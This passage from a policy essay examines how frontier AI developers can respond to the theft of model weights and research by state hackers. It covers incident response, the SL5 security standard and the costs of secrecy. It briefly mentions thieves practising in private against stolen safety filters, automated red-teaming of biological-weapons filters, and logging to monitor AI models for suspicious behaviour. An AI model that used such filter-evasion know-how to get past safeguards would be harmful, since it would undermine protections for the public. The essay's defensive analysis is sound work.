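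Late hardening succeeds or fails mainly on whether it protects the latest model, however many the company lost before. Each new model makes the earlier ones commercially obsolete, and a rival with the newest weights has little use for the rest. This holds even though the scenario has only three main models before the end of 2027, so two thefts would cover two-thirds of them.

Security professionals Dean polled at workshops largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. They also thought the highest level of protection would need government help. Nobody has confirmed such a theft, so people still dispute how often it happens. The critics were right about distillation, which the scenario's security forecast left out. If the American agencies' account is accurate, Chinese companies have copied abilities from one model after another without taking any weights.

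### RAND's refusal to put a number on the damage

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues described weaknesses and defences and did not forecast the losses from theft, citing Dean's work as an example of the quantitative approach. They left each company to judge which of its insights are worth protecting. They write that theft could compress years of AI progress for an adversary, but this depends on conditions that include the thief's own resources and how soon others would find the same idea, so the claim describes a possible case rather than a typical one.

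This caution is sensible, since every input to the stolen-share model is a guess. But a company that declines to estimate the damage must still decide whether to spend on stronger security, and if it spends nothing, it has in effect assumed a low figure. Even rough inputs can show which uncertainty matters most. For a company with the top row's inputs, whether a foothold remains matters more after two years than whether the original thief took 60 or 100 per cent.

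RAND's most useful contribution to the estimate concerns timing. The strictest protection requires isolated buildings, staff with security clearances and separate suppliers, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say can take years to arrange. In the model, protection starts when these measures take effect, not when the company announces them. Suppose a developer with the top row's inputs decides today and needs two years to finish. About 94 per cent of its secrets' value at that point will come from work it has not yet done, and a capable thief can keep copying that work too until the measures take effect.

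## What can a developer still do about secrets it assumes are lost?

A developer that assumes thieves already have its secrets can still limit what they do with them and protect what it makes next. General advice on cyber incidents, such as NIST's, covers only part of this. It deals with detecting and removing intruders and restoring systems, which does not affect copies already stolen. Guidance on stolen AI models is only beginning to appear. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, called for playbooks (response plans written in advance) that cover the theft of model weights and allow for intruders who stay a long time. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked incident playbooks third among the most cost-effective improvements.

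### Finding out what the intruder could reach

The developer first has to list everything the intruder's accounts and machines could open, and from what date. It will seldom find proof of what the intruder copied, so it is safest to assume the intruder copied everything within reach. This assumption does little harm with keys and passwords, because the developer can replace them. It can do much more harm with research plans, if the developer drops a good project because it wrongly believes a rival has it.

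A developer may have to assume that many secrets are lost even after a small break-in. In July 2026 Hacktron, a security start-up, took over two OpenAI employees' accounts and reached the company's internal code, according to Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*. Hacktron left only a harmless proposed change as proof. If the intruder had been hostile, OpenAI would have had to treat all the code those accounts could open as stolen.

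To work out when a break-in began, a developer needs logs from before it started, which at F5 meant logs going back more than a year. Anthropic aims to have comprehensive central records of its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI models. The drawback is that it would have to monitor its own researchers closely.

### Replacing keys and rebuilding systems

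A developer should remove the intruder before replacing the keys, because an intruder who still has access can copy the new ones too. It should then replace all the keys at once, since an intruder who sees one key fail has a reason to use the others quickly. This can interrupt services, as Microsoft found when it replaced its signing keys.

Suppliers' access needs the same treatment. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day the company announced the model's limited release. Cutting off that access would stop the group from using the model again.

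Rebuilding a system helps when an intruder has learned how it works. But as LastPass found, the intruder may still know which employees can open the most valuable files. The developer therefore also has to change who holds access and warn those employees. If the intruder took source code, the developer can also search it for flaws, and an AI developer may have better tools for this than the intruder.

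The intruder may also have altered something. Anthropic now cryptographically signs all the text its models exchange with its internal systems, and has built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. The signatures have exposed one rare, harmless fault. Such checks can reveal tampering but do nothing about theft, and building them often takes engineers the developer needs for its next model.

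### Making the stolen copy less useful

A developer can sometimes change whatever the stolen secret works against. For example, a thief who has copied the filters that block dangerous requests can practise evading them in private until the developer replaces them. Testing the replacements can be quick. Anthropic's automated attack system took one or two days to match or beat the best attacks on its biological-weapons filters that people had developed over weeks to months.

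Other secrets lose value only if many organisations act. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Eight companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged everyone to move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. If somebody steals one of these discoveries, they will have fewer systems to attack if more have already moved. But organisations that had no part in the discovery bear the cost of moving.

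A developer could also publish a stolen training method to end the thief's advantage. Because this gives the method to everyone, it makes sense only if the most dangerous rival already has it.

### Warnings and court orders

A developer can still tell others about the theft. Customers need to know what was taken to protect themselves, as RSA's customers found while they waited for new tokens. Other developers may use the same compromised software or have hired the same spy, and a government can compare the intruder's methods with secret intelligence. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked sharing threat and incident information second in importance, behind a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage. Some of the agenda's contributors work for a company that sells security testing, but they did not list incident sharing among the recommendations that would help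 its business.

A warning can embarrass the developer, invite lawsuits and reveal to the intruder that somebody has noticed. Developers can reduce the last risk by warning privately first. OpenAI now has a response plan that covers investigation, containment and reporting to outsiders, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

An American court can order a former employee or a competitor to stop using a trade secret and hand over copies. The order binds only people the owner can identify and the court can reach, so a foreign intelligence service can ignore it, as can, in practice, someone who downloaded the file anonymously. Anthropic's takedown notices for Claude Code ran into the same limit. Suing also takes time, and the owner has to show that it took reasonable measures to keep the secret, so a developer that hardens its security late has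 a stronger case over secrets stolen afterward than over those stolen before.

### Protecting a secret before it exists

None of these responses can undo the theft of a training method or a set of weights. A developer should therefore rank its assets by how long each will stay useful and how likely it is that nobody has copied it yet. A future model ranks high on both, provided the protection is ready before training produces anything worth stealing.

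OpenAI already has a rule of this kind for its most dangerous models. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach that threshold in hacking. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that OpenAI slowed its scaling, with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, to get its safeguards ready. The main worry was what the model itself might do, but the same delay can give a company time to guard against thieves.

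### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for protecting future models. This preliminary draft, dated March, sets out what a developer would need to reach RAND's highest security level. It comes from a non-profit task force that consulted security staff from AI developers, government and data-centre companies.

Thiergart and colleagues want to protect a developer's most capable models and any research or software that would help an adversary build comparable ones. They also want to protect the data that goes into the models, which an attacker could poison, and the models' answers, which a rival could use for distillation. They mainly consider a company close to automating AI research, because its best models would be worth more doing research internally than serving customers.

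In this design, the research network has no connection to the outside world. Inside it, models are kept in smaller zones called Weight Enclaves, each in a single building. The enclaves run only code that staff have tested and signed, so researchers can't program interactively there. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and each organisation sets its own limit. At 6 kilobytes a second, for example, a thief would need more than ten years to copy a 2-terabyte model, but only about half a second to copy a page of research notes.

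That limit also applies to the models' legitimate output, so only about 1,000 words a second could leave. A company running thousands of AI researchers would quickly exceed this. Thiergart and colleagues therefore suggest removing the models' reasoning and condensing their results before anything leaves the enclave.

The secure areas would have no wireless devices and normally no windows, with shielding against stray radio signals. Two cleared people would have to be present at all times. The company would repeat background checks every 13 to 18 months, more often for people with more access. But a private company can't investigate its staff as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that private checks are enough.

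The chips will probably take the longest. An AI chip would have to encrypt its links to other chips and hide its memory from the computer that houses it, even if an attacker controls that computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for part of this protection. Such features take years to develop and must be in the design before it goes to the factory, so a developer cannot add them to chips it already has.

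Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The first draft therefore covers only measures that need long preparation, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has proposed a two-to-three-year government effort with the same aim.

Those dates may be too late for the model the standard is mainly meant to protect. Anthropic thinks its AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments to measure how much they would reduce productivity, though it had put little effort into their physical security. If both forecasts are right, the first automated researcher could exist a year or more before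 anyone can protect it at SL5.

### What developers have in place now

Anthropic protects its most capable models under its ASL-3 standard, which is part of its own scale, not RAND's. When Anthropic introduced the standard in May 2025, the measures against weight theft included limits on the rate of outgoing data, approval by two people, and control over the software on employees' computers. These measures were aimed at non-state attackers. Blockport reported that OpenAI encrypts its weights and requires several people to approve sensitive actions. OpenAI follows general information security standards, which do not test whether a company can resist a foreign intelligence service.

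According to Faisal, the *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 that security reviews put both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, but Anthropic's risk report in August described state attackers using unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no leading developer met that standard. A developer at this level should assume that a determined state could copy its next model.

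Published policies are a poor guide to actual defences. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The scores cover much more than security, and they are based on what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do.

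Both companies are still strengthening their defences. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they have hired people from American intelligence agencies to counter spying. Anthropic aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027.

### What strict secrecy costs

Strict secrecy slows research because it makes it harder for researchers to try ideas quickly and combine them with colleagues' ideas. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, because staff would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks.

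Secrecy also makes outside scrutiny harder. Anthropic removed parts of its public security plans, partly to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders cannot check everything it has promised. When fewer employees know how a model works, fewer can object if it is dangerous. Recruitment may suffer too, because the SL5 draft would require people with high access to report foreign contacts and travel and accept restrictions on later jobs. AI developers also employ many people who are not American citizens, and the draft leaves open how to screen them.

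Strict secrecy may bring little benefit if rivals soon find the same ideas. Suppose it slows a developer's research by 20 per cent while its rival keeps its usual pace. The developer then loses 2.4 months of its lead each year. If theft would have cut the lead from seven months to five, the delay exceeds the two months saved within the first year. If theft would have cut the lead from 12 months to seven, secrecy is worthwhile for about two years, after which the accumulated delay exceeds the five months saved.

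Supporters of stronger security reply that the most valuable secrets do not exist yet. Harjas argues that if China obtained an automated researcher, the American lead would disappear just when developers needed time to make such systems safe. The evidence that ideas spread within months is a weak answer because it concerns methods that people had to learn and apply. A stolen automated researcher could, as Aschenbrenner warned, make its own discoveries.

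Harjas also concludes that American companies should not push AI further until they can resist state hackers. This conclusion is harder to accept, because rivals could use the delay to catch up without stealing anything. A developer can shorten the delay by preparing early and imposing the strictest rules only when a model warrants them, which is why the six-month switch-on time in the SL5 draft matters.

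Even so, a company alone bears the slower research that security measures cause, while the whole country shares the benefit, so it will probably do too little. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the federal government should treat the companies' security as its own responsibility. *AI Security Priorities* recommends public investment in measures that no company can justify commercially.

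### One year and a limited budget

Suppose a developer can do only one of two projects this year. The first would take three months and secure its existing research notes. The second would take nine months and protect the weights from its next training run, which ends in ten months. Assume that the notes are worth 100 units to a rival today, that the weights will be worth the same when finished, that each has a 50 per cent chance of being stolen if left unprotected, and that the protection works.

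The notes lose half their value every six months, so they are worth about 71 units when the first project ends. If there is a 60 per cent chance that an intruder has already copied them, the project saves 71 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 14 units. Protecting the weights saves 100 × 0.5, or 50 units.

| Project | Circumstances | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 60% chance already copied, value halves every 6 months | 14 |
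| Notes | Not yet copied, value halves every 6 months | 35 |
| Notes | Not yet copied, value halves every 3 years | 47 |
| Weights | Protection ready before training ends | 50 |
| Weights | Protection ready after half the danger has passed | 25 |

In the first case, the notes would have to be worth about three and a half times as much as the weights to justify spending the money on them. The choice is much closer if the developer has good evidence that nobody has copied the notes and they contain techniques that will stay useful for years. If the weights project is likely to overrun, the developer should protect uncopied notes instead.

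The developer can also divide the work more finely. It should first check whether an intruder still has access, because that intruder could defeat either project. Most of the notes describe old work, so it can leave them where they are and restrict the few that explain the next training run or an unusually durable technique. Moving a few dozen documents and letting fewer people open them takes far less work than securing the whole archive, and it denies a rich rival part of the recipe for training its own version.
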